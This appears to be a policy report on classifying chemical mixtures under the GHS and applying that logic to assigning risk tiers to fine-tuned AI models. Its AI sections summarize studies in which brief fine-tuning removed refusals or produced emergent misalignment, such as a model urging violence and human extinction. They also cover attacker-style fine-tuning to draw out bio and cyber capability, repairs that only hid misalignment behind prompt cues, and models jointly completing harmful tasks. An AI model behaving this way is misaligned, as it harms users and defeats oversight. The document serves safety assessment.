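### Cut-off values and when to ignore them

For several hazard classes, a classifier who has to rely on the ingredients compares their concentrations with a cut-off value, also called a concentration limit in the GHS. For example, a mixture with at least 0.1% of a Category 1 carcinogen goes into Category 1 for cancer.

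For skin damage, the classifier usually adds up the concentrations of the corrosive ingredients and, separately, those of the irritant ingredients. A mixture counts as corrosive if corrosive ingredients make up 5% or more of it. It counts as an irritant if it contains at least 1% but less than 5% corrosive ingredients, or 10% or more irritant ingredients. Addition can fail for strong acids, strong bases, phenols and some other chemicals that damage skin at low concentrations. For these, 1% of a corrosive ingredient makes the whole mixture corrosive, and 3% of an irritant makes it an irritant.

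A generic cut-off will be too high for some ingredients and too low for others. Suppose the cut-off for a hazard is 1%, but the supplier knows that an ingredient causes harm at 0.2%. The supplier should then classify a mixture containing 0.2% of that ingredient as hazardous, and OSHA legally requires this.

Departing from a cut-off in the other direction takes more evidence. To leave a mixture unclassified when an ingredient exceeds the cut-off, a supplier needs conclusive data that the hazard will not appear at that concentration. The data must rule out the ingredient becoming more hazardous in the mixture than it is when pure. The supplier should also keep documents that support any departure from a cut-off, in case an inspector asks for them.

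### Calculating the acute toxicity of a mixture

For acute toxicity, classifiers use a formula instead of a cut-off. *C* is the percentage of an ingredient in the mixture, and ATE is that ingredient's acute toxicity estimate:

100 / ATEmix = *C*₁/ATE₁ + *C*₂/ATE₂ + …

Consider a cleaning product that is 4% a poison with an ATE of 20 mg/kg, 30% a solvent with an ATE of 600 mg/kg, and 66% water. Water counts as harmless, so the classifier leaves it out:

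100 / ATEmix = 4/20 + 30/600 = 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25

ATEmix = 100 / 0.25 = 400 mg/kg

The formula adds up fractions of a lethal dose, meaning the dose that kills half the rats. A rat that swallows 100 mg of the product per kilogram of body weight takes in 4 mg/kg of the poison, a fifth of the poison's lethal dose, and 30 mg/kg of the solvent, a twentieth of the solvent's. Together these make a quarter of a lethal dose, so a full dose is four times as much product, or 400 mg/kg. This puts the product in Category 4, whose label carries an exclamation mark and the words "Harmful if swallowed".

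Now suppose a new study halves the poison's ATE to 10 mg/kg:

100 / ATEmix = 4/10 + 30/600 = 0.45

ATEmix ≈ 222 mg/kg

The product moves to Category 3, and its label needs a skull and crossbones and the words "Toxic if swallowed". The poison stays in Category 2, which runs from 5 to 50 mg/kg, so its label does not change. The company that makes the cleaning product will learn of this only if it reads the new figure in the poison's data sheet or finds the study on its own. Any new value for the poison of about 14 mg/kg or less would change the product's category.

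If the company had tested the finished product, that test would take precedence, and the new study of one ingredient would not automatically change the label. A careful supplier would still want to know why the two results differed.

The classifier can normally leave out any ingredient that makes up less than 1% of the mixture, but a strong poison can be dangerous in smaller amounts. If a product contained 0.5% of a substance with an ATE of 1 mg/kg in otherwise harmless material, the formula would give 200 mg/kg, which is Category 3. Under the GHS, classifiers should therefore include a smaller ingredient if they have reason to think it affects the classification, especially if it is in Category 1 or 2.

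Sometimes a supplier knows an ingredient's category but not its ATE. The GHS provides a substitute value for each category, set near the toxic end of the range. For swallowed substances, these are:

| Category of the ingredient | Range (mg/kg) | Value used in the formula (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | 5 |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | 100 |
| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | 500 |
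| 5 | over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 2,500 |

If the maker of the cleaning product knew only that the poison was in Category 2, it would have to use 5 mg/kg instead of 20. The result would be about 118 mg/kg, which would put the product in Category 3. The company therefore has a good reason to ask its supplier for the exact figure.

### When nobody has tested an ingredient

If an ingredient has no ATE, an expert may be able to estimate one from its effects by another route of exposure, such as through the skin, or from cases of human poisoning, other toxicity tests or data on closely related chemicals. Without a usable estimate, the classifier bases the calculation on the other ingredients.

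What happens next depends on how much of the mixture consists of ingredients with unknown toxicity. Up to a total of 10%, the classifier uses the ordinary formula, which in effect treats these ingredients as harmless. Above 10%, the classifier subtracts their percentage, *U*, from the 100 on the left:

(100 − *U*) / ATEmix = *C*₁/ATE₁ + *C*₂/ATE₂ + …

Suppose that the cleaning product contains the original poison at 20 mg/kg, but an untested ingredient replaces 30 percentage points of the water. The sum on the right is still 0.25:

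70 / ATEmix = 0.25

ATEmix = 280 mg/kg

The product moves from Category 4 to Category 3. The correction amounts to assuming that the untested ingredient is as toxic as the rest of the mixture as a whole, including the remaining water. That assumption could be badly wrong. If tests later gave the ingredient an ATE of 5 mg/kg, the mixture's ATE would be 16 mg/kg, which is in Category 2. If the ingredient were harmless, the mixture's ATE would return to 400 mg/kg, which is in Category 4.

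Here the GHS gives a supplier a commercial reason to run a test, which it rarely does elsewhere. A good result for the untested ingredient would give the cleaning product a milder label. But this incentive exists only for some mixtures. If the untested ingredient made up 10% of the product, the ordinary formula would give 400 mg/kg, so a test could not improve the category. If the other 70% of the product were plain water, the sum would be zero and the correction would change nothing, so the mixture would have no acute toxicity category, however toxic the untested ingredient was.

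The GHS partly makes up for this by requiring a statement. If an untested mixture contains 1% or more of an ingredient with no usable information, the supplier must state that "x percent of the mixture consists of ingredient(s) of unknown acute toxicity". For the cleaning product, x is 30. Under the UN text, each authority can decide whether the statement goes on the label, the data sheet or both, or leave the choice to the supplier. OSHA requires it on both, as does the EU's CLP text, which REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* reproduces.

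The statement is useful because it distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of safety, which an ordinary label does not do. But shoppers may not know how to interpret it, since "30 percent unknown" could describe a thickener or a strong poison.

### Synergy and antagonism

The formula assumes that the ingredients' effects add up. A mixture can be more toxic than the formula predicts (synergy) or less toxic (antagonism). One ingredient may increase the body's absorption of another, as *Integrating “One Health” Concepts in the Design of Sustainable Systems* explains, or reduce it. An ingredient may also prevent the body from breaking down a poison. Some insecticides contain piperonyl butoxide because it blocks enzymes that insects use to break down the active ingredient.

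The GHS requires much less evidence to act on synergy than on antagonism. A classifier must consider all available information about possible synergy, but may use antagonism to justify a milder category only if there is sufficient data. This makes sense because suppliers gain from a milder label, so they already have a reason to look for antagonism. Overlooking synergy can also leave people handling a poison with too little protection, while overlooking antagonism usually leads only to an unnecessarily strong warning.

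The rule on synergy has two weaknesses. It covers only information that is already available, so a supplier need not test the mixture for interactions. It also does not specify how far to adjust the calculated value. Synergy that made the original cleaning product one-third more potent would lower its ATE from 400 to 300 mg/kg and move it just inside Category 3. Two experts who read the same study could reasonably disagree about whether the effect was that large.

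Pesticide regulators have seen combined effects in practice. Emulsifiers and organic solvents can make a pesticide much more toxic to some organisms than data on its active substance would suggest, and nobody can yet predict these cases accurately, according to *Ecotox formulation guidance* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's pesticide regulator. Not all of these cases are synergy, because a solvent may itself be toxic, and the GHS formula would count that toxicity if the classifier had data on the solvent.

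How often researchers find synergy depends partly on how they predict a mixture's effect if its ingredients don't interact, because the same result can count as synergy under one model but not another. The GHS formula uses concentration addition, which treats each ingredient as if it were a stronger or weaker version of the others. Another model, independent action, treats each ingredient as a separate chance of harm. If one chemical alone would affect 20% of the test organisms and another would affect 30%, independent action predicts that the mixture will affect 44%, because 56% (80% × 70%) would escape both.

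In *Equations for estimating binary mixture toxicity*, Schultz and Dawson compared the toxicity of two-chemical mixtures with the predictions of both models. Some mixtures were slightly more toxic than predicted, some matched one or both predictions, and others were less toxic or clearly antagonistic. Every mixture contained methyl-2-chloroacetoacetate, so the results cannot provide a general rate of synergy for products on sale.

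### How often the formula is right

*Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared the formula with animal tests for 671 products from eight companies. The products were 620 agrochemicals, such as pesticides, and 51 antimicrobial cleaning products. The formula and the tests gave the same GHS category for 70% of the agrochemicals, 98% of the cleaning products and 72% of the products overall.

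| Category in animal tests | Products | Formula too mild | Formula agreed | Formula too severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 236 | 85 | 134 | 17 |
| 5 or unclassified | 381 | 0 | 337 | 44 |

The 72% makes the formula look better than it is, because putting every product in the mildest group would have been right 57% of the time. Tests placed 290 products in Categories 2 to 4. The formula classified 122 of them (42%) too mildly, including 95 that it put in the mildest group. No product was in Category 1 and only four were in Category 2, so the study provides almost no evidence about the strongest poisons.

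Hamm and colleagues also compared the formula with test results using the four categories of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which requires much stricter warnings and protective equipment for products at or below 500 mg/kg. The formula and the tests agreed on 55% of products across the four categories, and on 82% when the researchers treated everything above 500 mg/kg as a single group. Most of that 82% were the 514 products that both methods placed above 500 mg/kg. Of the 119 products that tests placed at or below 500 mg/kg, the formula placed 81 above it, so a worker relying on the formula could have had too little protection with about two-thirds of the products that needed the stricter precautions.

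Some of these errors may come from how the researchers handled the test results. When a test gave only a range, such as 300 to 2,000 mg/kg, they used the most toxic value, in this case 300. This may have put some products in Category 3 that belonged in Category 4, making the formula seem to understate their toxicity.

Animal tests are also an imperfect standard. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) compared repeated tests of up to 2,441 chemicals. On average, a second test put a chemical in the same category as the first only 60% of the time. The researchers could not trace the differences to the chemicals' structure, properties or uses, and concluded that they probably came from variation among the animals or in how laboratories ran the tests. They estimated a margin of error of a factor of about 1.7 in either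 direction. A result of 400 mg/kg is therefore compatible with values from about 230 to 695 mg/kg, a range that covers parts of Categories 3 and 4.

The formula's higher agreement rate (72%, against 60% for a second rat study) doesn't show that it is more reliable, because more than half of the products in Hamm and colleagues' set belonged to one broad, mild group, where agreement is easy. But variation in the tests explains some of the formula's apparent bias. When most products are mild, chance will make more of them look too toxic than too safe in the tests, so the formula will seem to underestimate their toxicity. Chance is a poor explanation for the ten products that tests put in Category 3 and the formula put above 2,000 mg/kg, since the two values differ by a factor of more than six. The treatment of ranges could account for some of those.

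Kurth, Wend and colleagues (2018) at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) report a similar problem in *A comparative assessment of the CLP calculation method and in vivo testing*. They found that calculation underestimated toxicity by mouth and inhalation for about 45% of the pesticide products that animal tests had classified. It underestimated skin irritation for 22% of products, eye irritation for 6% and skin allergy for 34%. They note that laboratory tests without live animals have missed hazards in pesticides at similar rates.

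*Comparative cytotoxicity of plant protection products and their active ingredients* reports that the calculation was right for 80% of pesticide products but missed 31% of those that tests had classified. In Hamm and colleagues' data, the calculation put 33% of the Category 2 to 4 products into the mildest group. The similar rates suggest that the weakness is not peculiar to one set of products.

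Corvaro, Gehen and colleagues (2016) were more enthusiastic. In *GHS additivity formula*, they analysed 225 agrochemical products that already had animal data, and in the subtitle they called the formula "a true replacement method" for animal testing. That description fits the cleaning products in Hamm and colleagues' study better than the more toxic pesticides.

These error rates don't measure how often synergy occurs, because the formula can also fail when a supplier has poor data on an ingredient, when an ingredient below 1% matters more than expected, or when the animal test was misleading.

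### What regulators and critics propose

HSE's *Toxicology* says British regulators want companies to consider the calculation before any test on vertebrate animals. BfR's *Application of the calculation method in regulatory risk assessment*, a set of slides giving a regulator's view, rejects the idea that animal studies are the "ultimate gold standard" for pesticides. It points out that technicians and pathologists affect the results, and that the terms they use change over the years.

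For example, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment*, an EU evaluation, records that nobody carried out acute toxicity studies on a product called Lithos CornProtect and that its classification came from the additivity formula. The experts had enough toxicological data on every ingredient except one, which made up more than 10% of the product. They were concerned about the effects of repeated exposure to that ingredient, which an acute toxicity formula cannot address. They also suggested examining inhalation further, because particles smaller than 50 micrometres made up more than 1% of the product by weight.

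Kurth and colleagues want regulators to use an integrated assessment instead of relying on a single method. Assessors would weigh all the available information on a product and consider what makes each prediction more or less reliable. This would extend the weight-of-evidence approach to mixtures, but it would take more expert time than the formula and might produce less consistent results. *Integrating "One Health" Concepts* recommends testing the complete product on cells or animals to check whether addition holds. Schultz and Dawson propose equations that also use data on how chemicals react and how their toxicity changes over time. The equations predicted toxicity well for Schultz and Dawson's own mixtures, but most suppliers will not have such detailed data on every ingredient.

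A sensible compromise would be to calculate first and test only where an error would matter. The cleaning product at 400 mg/kg is within a factor of 1.7 of the Category 3 boundary, so it would deserve a closer look, perhaps starting with tests on cells. A product at 4,000 mg/kg usually wouldn't need one, unless it contained solvents or emulsifiers that might increase absorption. Regulators could also test a random sample of the products cleared by calculation, because checking only products near the boundaries would have missed some of the largest errors in Hamm and colleagues' data.

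Other proposals deal with mixtures that no company makes on purpose, such as the combination of chemicals a person encounters in food, furniture and water. In 2020 the Dutch and Swedish governments proposed a mixture assessment factor for REACH, the Food Packaging Forum reported. Regulators would divide the acceptable exposure to each chemical by a fixed number to leave room for the others. If their effects added up, five chemicals each at 80% of its own limit would together reach four times the acceptable total. Dividing each limit by five would keep the combined exposure within that total. Because the factor would control exposure rather than hazard, the label on the cleaning product would not change.

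## When does a fine-tuned model need a tier of its own?

Anyone who fine-tunes a model should check it again, but the new version needs a different tier only if the training added a dangerous capability or weakened safeguards that the old tier depended on. In experiments, a little training often weakened safeguards, while adding a capability was harder. The European Union's guidelines rely mainly on how much computation the fine-tuning took, which is a poor indicator of either change.

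### What chemical law requires after a reaction

When a reaction during manufacture yields a new product, the supplier has to evaluate and classify that product separately, because the ingredients' hazards don't predict the product's. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a poisonous gas, but together they form table salt. The United Nations text makes an exception for substances that react slowly with air or with each other, or that gradually form polymers. Classifiers can normally ignore the products of these reactions because there is too little of them to affect the classification.

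Other reactions happen later, when a customer heats the product or combines it with something else. OSHA revised its Hazard Communication Standard in May 2024 partly to clarify the duty to cover these. Manufacturers and importers must include hazards from a chemical's intrinsic properties, including those from a change in its physical form and from "chemical reaction products associated with known or reasonably anticipated uses or applications". *OSHA HCS Amendments Primarily Align with GHS Rev 7* (2024), a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, explains that hazards from reaction products go on the data sheet but need not appear on the label. OSHA thought listing them on the container might confuse people about the immediate danger from its contents.

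Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. The final rule dropped the proposed phrase "under normal conditions of use and foreseeable emergencies", and OSHA regards the new wording as a rephrasing of a duty companies already had. Another law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*, calls the change potentially significant, though less challenging than the original proposal. Courts had dealt with downstream hazards before. In a case reproduced by Open Casebook, Durez sold a compound that its customers moulded into products such as pan handles, and the moulding released small amounts of phenol vapour. Durez challenged the official reading of its duty to disclose the hazard, and the court denied its petition.

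OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026) limits what a chemical manufacturer has to anticipate. If a chemical has a very wide range of uses, its manufacturer cannot reasonably foresee every combination. The manufacturer also does not have to know about reactions inside a customer's secret process. If the manufacturer learns of a new hazard that arises downstream, it has the usual three months to update the safety data sheet.

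The guidance also covers chains of reactions. If A and B form C, and C and D then form E, the manufacturer needs a data sheet for E, and also one for C if C can exist as a separate product. C needs no data sheet if it reacts further before anyone can isolate it. A similar rule would suit AI, because a model passes through thousands of intermediate states during fine-tuning, and only the versions that someone keeps and then uses or shares need a record.

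### Is fine-tuning more like dilution or reaction?

A diluted poison is still the same poison, and a supplier can calculate its new strength. Fine-tuning is more like a chemical reaction, because it changes how the model itself works and nobody can reliably calculate from the training data how the new version will behave.

Chlorine's hazard category is useless for classifying salt because the reaction that makes salt uses up the chlorine. A fine-tuned model, however, usually keeps most of its parent's abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that survive underneath, and that further training can quickly revive them. The parent's tier is therefore a sensible starting point for a derived model.

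The exception for slow reactions does not carry over to AI. It is justified only if a small amount of reaction makes little difference to the hazard, and a small amount of fine-tuning often changes a model's hazards substantially.

### How a little training changes behaviour

By 2023, researchers including Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning could make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this early work and notes that small amounts of data were enough, even when the data were harmless. A company that trained a model on ordinary business documents could therefore weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

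In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about many subjects and even on data that look harmless.

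In the first broad comparison under one procedure, Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They drew on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They left out items on the subject of the training, so a model trained on bad medical advice did not count as misaligned merely for giving more of it. Two other AI models judged the answers.

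The researchers measured how far each model moved from its original rate of bad answers towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave bad answers 10% of the time before training and 55% afterwards, the shift would be 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. These are the averages over all the datasets:

| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Change in general capability (percentage points) |
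|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Model size, given in each name in billions of parameters, had no clear relationship with the shift. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost competence, since a less competent model also gives bad answers. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but it has an unusual design, and the training method altered fewer of its parts than in the other models, so another method might affect it more.

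For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a second version of each model on the same prompts with the same settings, but with good answers in place of bad ones. These versions showed almost no shift. Both versions must have taken roughly the same amount of computation to train, so computation cannot explain why only the version trained on bad answers became misaligned.

Some of these changes may become predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such predictions could help a developer decide which models to test first, but it is too early to base a tier on them.

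### Uncovering a capability and adding one

The bare model's tier should change when fine-tuning adds a capability that the parent model lacked. Removing refusals adds no new capability, so if the developer has already tested the model with refusals switched off, only the system's tier may need to change.

OpenAI tried to produce both effects in gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, too little to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

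In biology, much of the improvement came from drawing out knowledge already in the model. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat an approximate expert score of 20%. But the fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two models scored about the same in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

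In cybersecurity, training had little to uncover because the original model never refused the test tasks. Training slightly improved its results on professional-level hacking puzzles, but within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses that the extra training did not fix, such as poor time management and stopping too soon.

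These results may not hold for newer models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release, which left less for fine-tuning to add. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, as AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed, and a model that narrowly fails a long attack might need only a little more training to succeed.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to ensure that their models had no dangerous biological knowledge to uncover. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that might contain such knowledge. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a later one. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects, but much worse on biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

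The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly defeated a safeguard the researchers had added to another model after its main training.

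The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defences held when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the models further. The models were also small, and the tests mostly used multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, because someone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data might be harder to obtain, since the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material they drew their data and questions from had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

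Partial filtering of training data may do little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

### Do the present rules track the hazard?

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so someone who modifies a model needs to know whether they have become a provider. The European Commission published guidelines on this question in July 2025. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a modifier may count as a provider after a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification as significant if it uses more than one-third of the computation used to train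 the original model.

WilmerHale describes the one-third threshold as indicative, which seems to allow a smaller modification to count if it makes a model much more dangerous. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed one-third. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, adds that a modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. The threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later training of a model always counts as part of that model's life cycle.

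The one-third threshold is far too high to catch the changes in these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and one-third of that is about 183 billion. Their longest attempt to restore dangerous knowledge used about 305 million tokens and would have needed to be roughly 600 times as long to cross the threshold. Much shorter training can remove refusals, and the fine-tuning techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would typically fall far below the threshold too.

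The threshold is still useful because most people who fine-tune models do so for harmless tasks. A small company that trains a model on its product catalogue shouldn't have to take on all the duties of a provider. Computation is also easier to measure than danger. The one-third rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should take on the full duties, but someone below the threshold may still have made a model more dangerous, and the rule gives them no reason to check.

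The "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU's Code of Practice is closer to what a tiering system needs. A company compares its model with a reference model that has already been assessed, looking at risk scenarios, scores on quick benchmarks, and known differences in capabilities and safeguards. A model that lost its refusals in a few hours of training should fail this test, however little computation the training used.

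Quick benchmarks can miss changes, though. Domingues and colleagues also gave their 104 models the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. Of the 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours in the fuller test. The models trained on flawed code averaged zero on the short test, despite a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination. A company that relies on the Code's test should therefore compare the models separately for each danger. The Code's test also applies only to companies that have signed the Code, and most modifiers are not providers.

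California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act does not define "substantially modified". A court could decide that a short period of training was substantial because of its effects, which would be difficult under the EU's one-third rule. But the developer decides first, and it could plausibly argue that an afternoon's training was minor. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so people who modify smaller open-weight models do not have to report anything.

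| Rule | What triggers it | Would it catch brief training that removes refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than one-third of the original training computation | Almost certainly not |
| Code of Practice | Not "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model | Yes, if the company has signed the code and tests refusals |
| California | "Substantially modified" version of a frontier model | Unclear |

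A better trigger would be any change that could weaken a safeguard or teach the model something relevant to a danger that the tiers cover. It would apply regardless of how much computation the change used, but the first check could be short.

### Which derived models could borrow their parent's results?

Even short checks add up when thousands of people modify the same model. Chemical suppliers avoid some testing by "bridging", which means classifying a mixture using data from similar mixtures. Four of the GHS's six bridging principles have plausible counterparts for AI, though each needs evidence that developers rarely publish.

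Compressing a model is the closest counterpart to diluting a chemical with water. Compression stores the model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware, and is not expected to add knowledge. A compressed model could keep the original model's tier after a short test of whether it still refuses harmful requests and of any capability that was close to a threshold.

A diluent must not change the toxicity of the other ingredients. Fine-tuning on harmless data also resembles dilution, but it can fail this condition. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The dilution principle might therefore hold for the model alone but not for the system with its safeguards. It should never justify a lower tier, because a weaker model is not necessarily safer. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B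 lost almost six points of general capability and still behaved worse.

**Batching.** A company might retrain a customer-service model every month with the same parent, method and kind of data, much as a chemical maker produces one batch after another. To rely on one test for all the versions, it would first have to repeat the training several times and show that the results differed from one another by much less than the distance to the next tier. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and data only once, so their study can't show how much chance affects the outcome. Exact copies of a model are easier to handle, because anyone can confirm that the files are identical.

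**Interpolation.** Performance can peak partway through training, so a model that is in the same tier after 1,000 and 10,000 steps may belong in a higher one after 5,000. Wallace and colleagues used a separate set of hacking puzzles to decide when to stop training, which would have been pointless if more training always helped. The developer should test several versions saved between the two points and base the tier on the worst result.

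Interpolating between different models would be riskier still. The shifts for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were 0.236 and 0.197, so someone interpolating by size alone might have predicted about 0.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, but the actual shift was 0.001. That estimate would have exaggerated the problem, but interpolation could as easily miss one.

**Substantial similarity.** A modifier might want to swap one collection of legal questions and answers for another in the training data, as a paint maker swaps solvents. A shared subject is not enough, because the good and bad versions of the training data in experiments by Domingues and colleagues had the same prompts but very different effects. The modifier would also have to check the quality of the answers and test the new model on each danger where the parent was near a threshold.

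Replacing the parent model but keeping the data should not qualify, because the eight models responded so differently. A modifier who claims that a repaired model is similar to its safe parent should test it with prompts that resemble the harmful training data. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some remedies for emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

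### Tiering open-weight models at their worst

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer cannot control how people train it. One response is to test the worst version that a capable attacker could make and assign that version's tier to the original model before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

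The obvious objection is that this would over-classify models. With enough data and computing power, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything, so every open-weight model would end up in the top tier, making the tier useless for telling models apart. Over-classification might also discourage releases that benefit researchers and small companies, even though very few users would try to make the models dangerous.

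A limit on the attacker's resources deals with much of this. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a large budget but could not build a similar model from scratch. This limit is sensible because an attacker who could build such a model wouldn't need the developer's. OSHA similarly requires manufacturers to consider reasonably anticipated uses but not every possible one. After worst-case testing within this limit, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the model.

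Even if few attackers can do the difficult work themselves, one expert can do it and share the result, which a novice then only has to download. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

A model's tier should not depend on whether equally capable models are already available, just as a poison stays in Category 2 even if a shop already sells ten others as strong. Availability is relevant to whether to release a model, and developers may argue that a new one adds little risk if others can already do the same. On most biology tests, OpenAI found another open-weight model that scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

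Worst-case tests can also under-classify a model. OpenAI's researchers list several reasons why they may not have reached their model's maximum capability, including small training sets, simple tools and no extra training on the biology text that the company had left out. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do. And OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release. Outside testers should repeat at least part of the work. A result just below a threshold should count as reaching it, because nobody can recall the model if a better method appears later.

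Most developers could not afford to copy OpenAI's study. They could start by testing a version without refusals, which is much cheaper, and run the full test only if that version came close to the threshold. A developer who had filtered dangerous material out of the training data could use the same full test to show that the knowledge was hard to restore, and so earn the model a lower tier than a similar unfiltered one. This would give companies a reason to filter properly.

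### Who should classify a derived model?

According to OSHA, American employers who buy a chemical can rely on the manufacturer's or importer's classification, but an employer that chooses to classify the chemical itself is responsible for getting it right. AI regulators could divide the work in a similar way among the original developer, the modifier and the company or website that hosts the model.

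The original developer knows the most about the model and should test the changes it can reasonably anticipate, such as compression, loss of refusals, and training in biology or hacking. It can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and OSHA's guidance would excuse it from trying. It could instead publish a list of the changes its tests covered, with the tier that applies to each. A modifier who stayed within the list could use the developer's result.

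Suppose Heron's developer, which runs the invented model only on its own servers, lets customers fine-tune it there. A hospital trains it to sort appointment letters, which is on the list, so the hospital's version keeps the bare model's tier. The developer automatically tests that version's refusals before the hospital can use it. A security company then trains Heron on ten years of records from real network attacks. This is not on the list, so the new version needs the full cyber test, even if the fine-tuning took a thousandth of the computation used to train the original model.

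The developer should run both tests, because it controls the servers and has the test equipment. It can test the finished model without reading the customer's data, which the customer may want to keep secret. Chemical manufacturers rarely have this option, because a customer's secret reaction takes place in the customer's own factory.

The original developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a modified version exists. Whoever made that version should then classify it, since only they know what the training data contained. It is reasonable to expect this of a company that sells the new version, but an anonymous hobbyist may not have the money or the inclination.

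The host could fill the gap, much as an importer takes responsibility for a chemical made abroad. It could require uploaders to record each model's parent, the kind of training and any test results, and it could run a short check of its own. A model with no test results would get its parent's worst-case tier, or a higher one if its training focused on a listed danger and went beyond what the parent's tests covered. Modifiers who thought this too strict could submit evidence for a lower tier.

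Hosts would object that they can't examine every upload in detail. A fair standard for them could be modeled on OSHA's test of "reasonable diligence". OSHA inspectors look for records showing that a company asked its suppliers for missing information, searched other sources and tried to classify the chemical itself. A host that had made similar efforts would not be at fault if one dangerous model got through, but it would have to remove the model once it learned of the danger. People could still exchange models privately.

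If a modifier or host finds that modest training has added a dangerous capability, it should also tell the original developer. Other people can probably do the same with the original model, so that model's worst-case tier may be too low, as may the tiers of any untested versions that depend on it.

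## Can models that are safe alone be dangerous together?

Yes, pairs of models in experiments completed harmful tasks that each model almost always failed or refused alone. There is less evidence about merged models and large teams, but enough to show that a company can't classify a system just by looking up the tier of each model in it.

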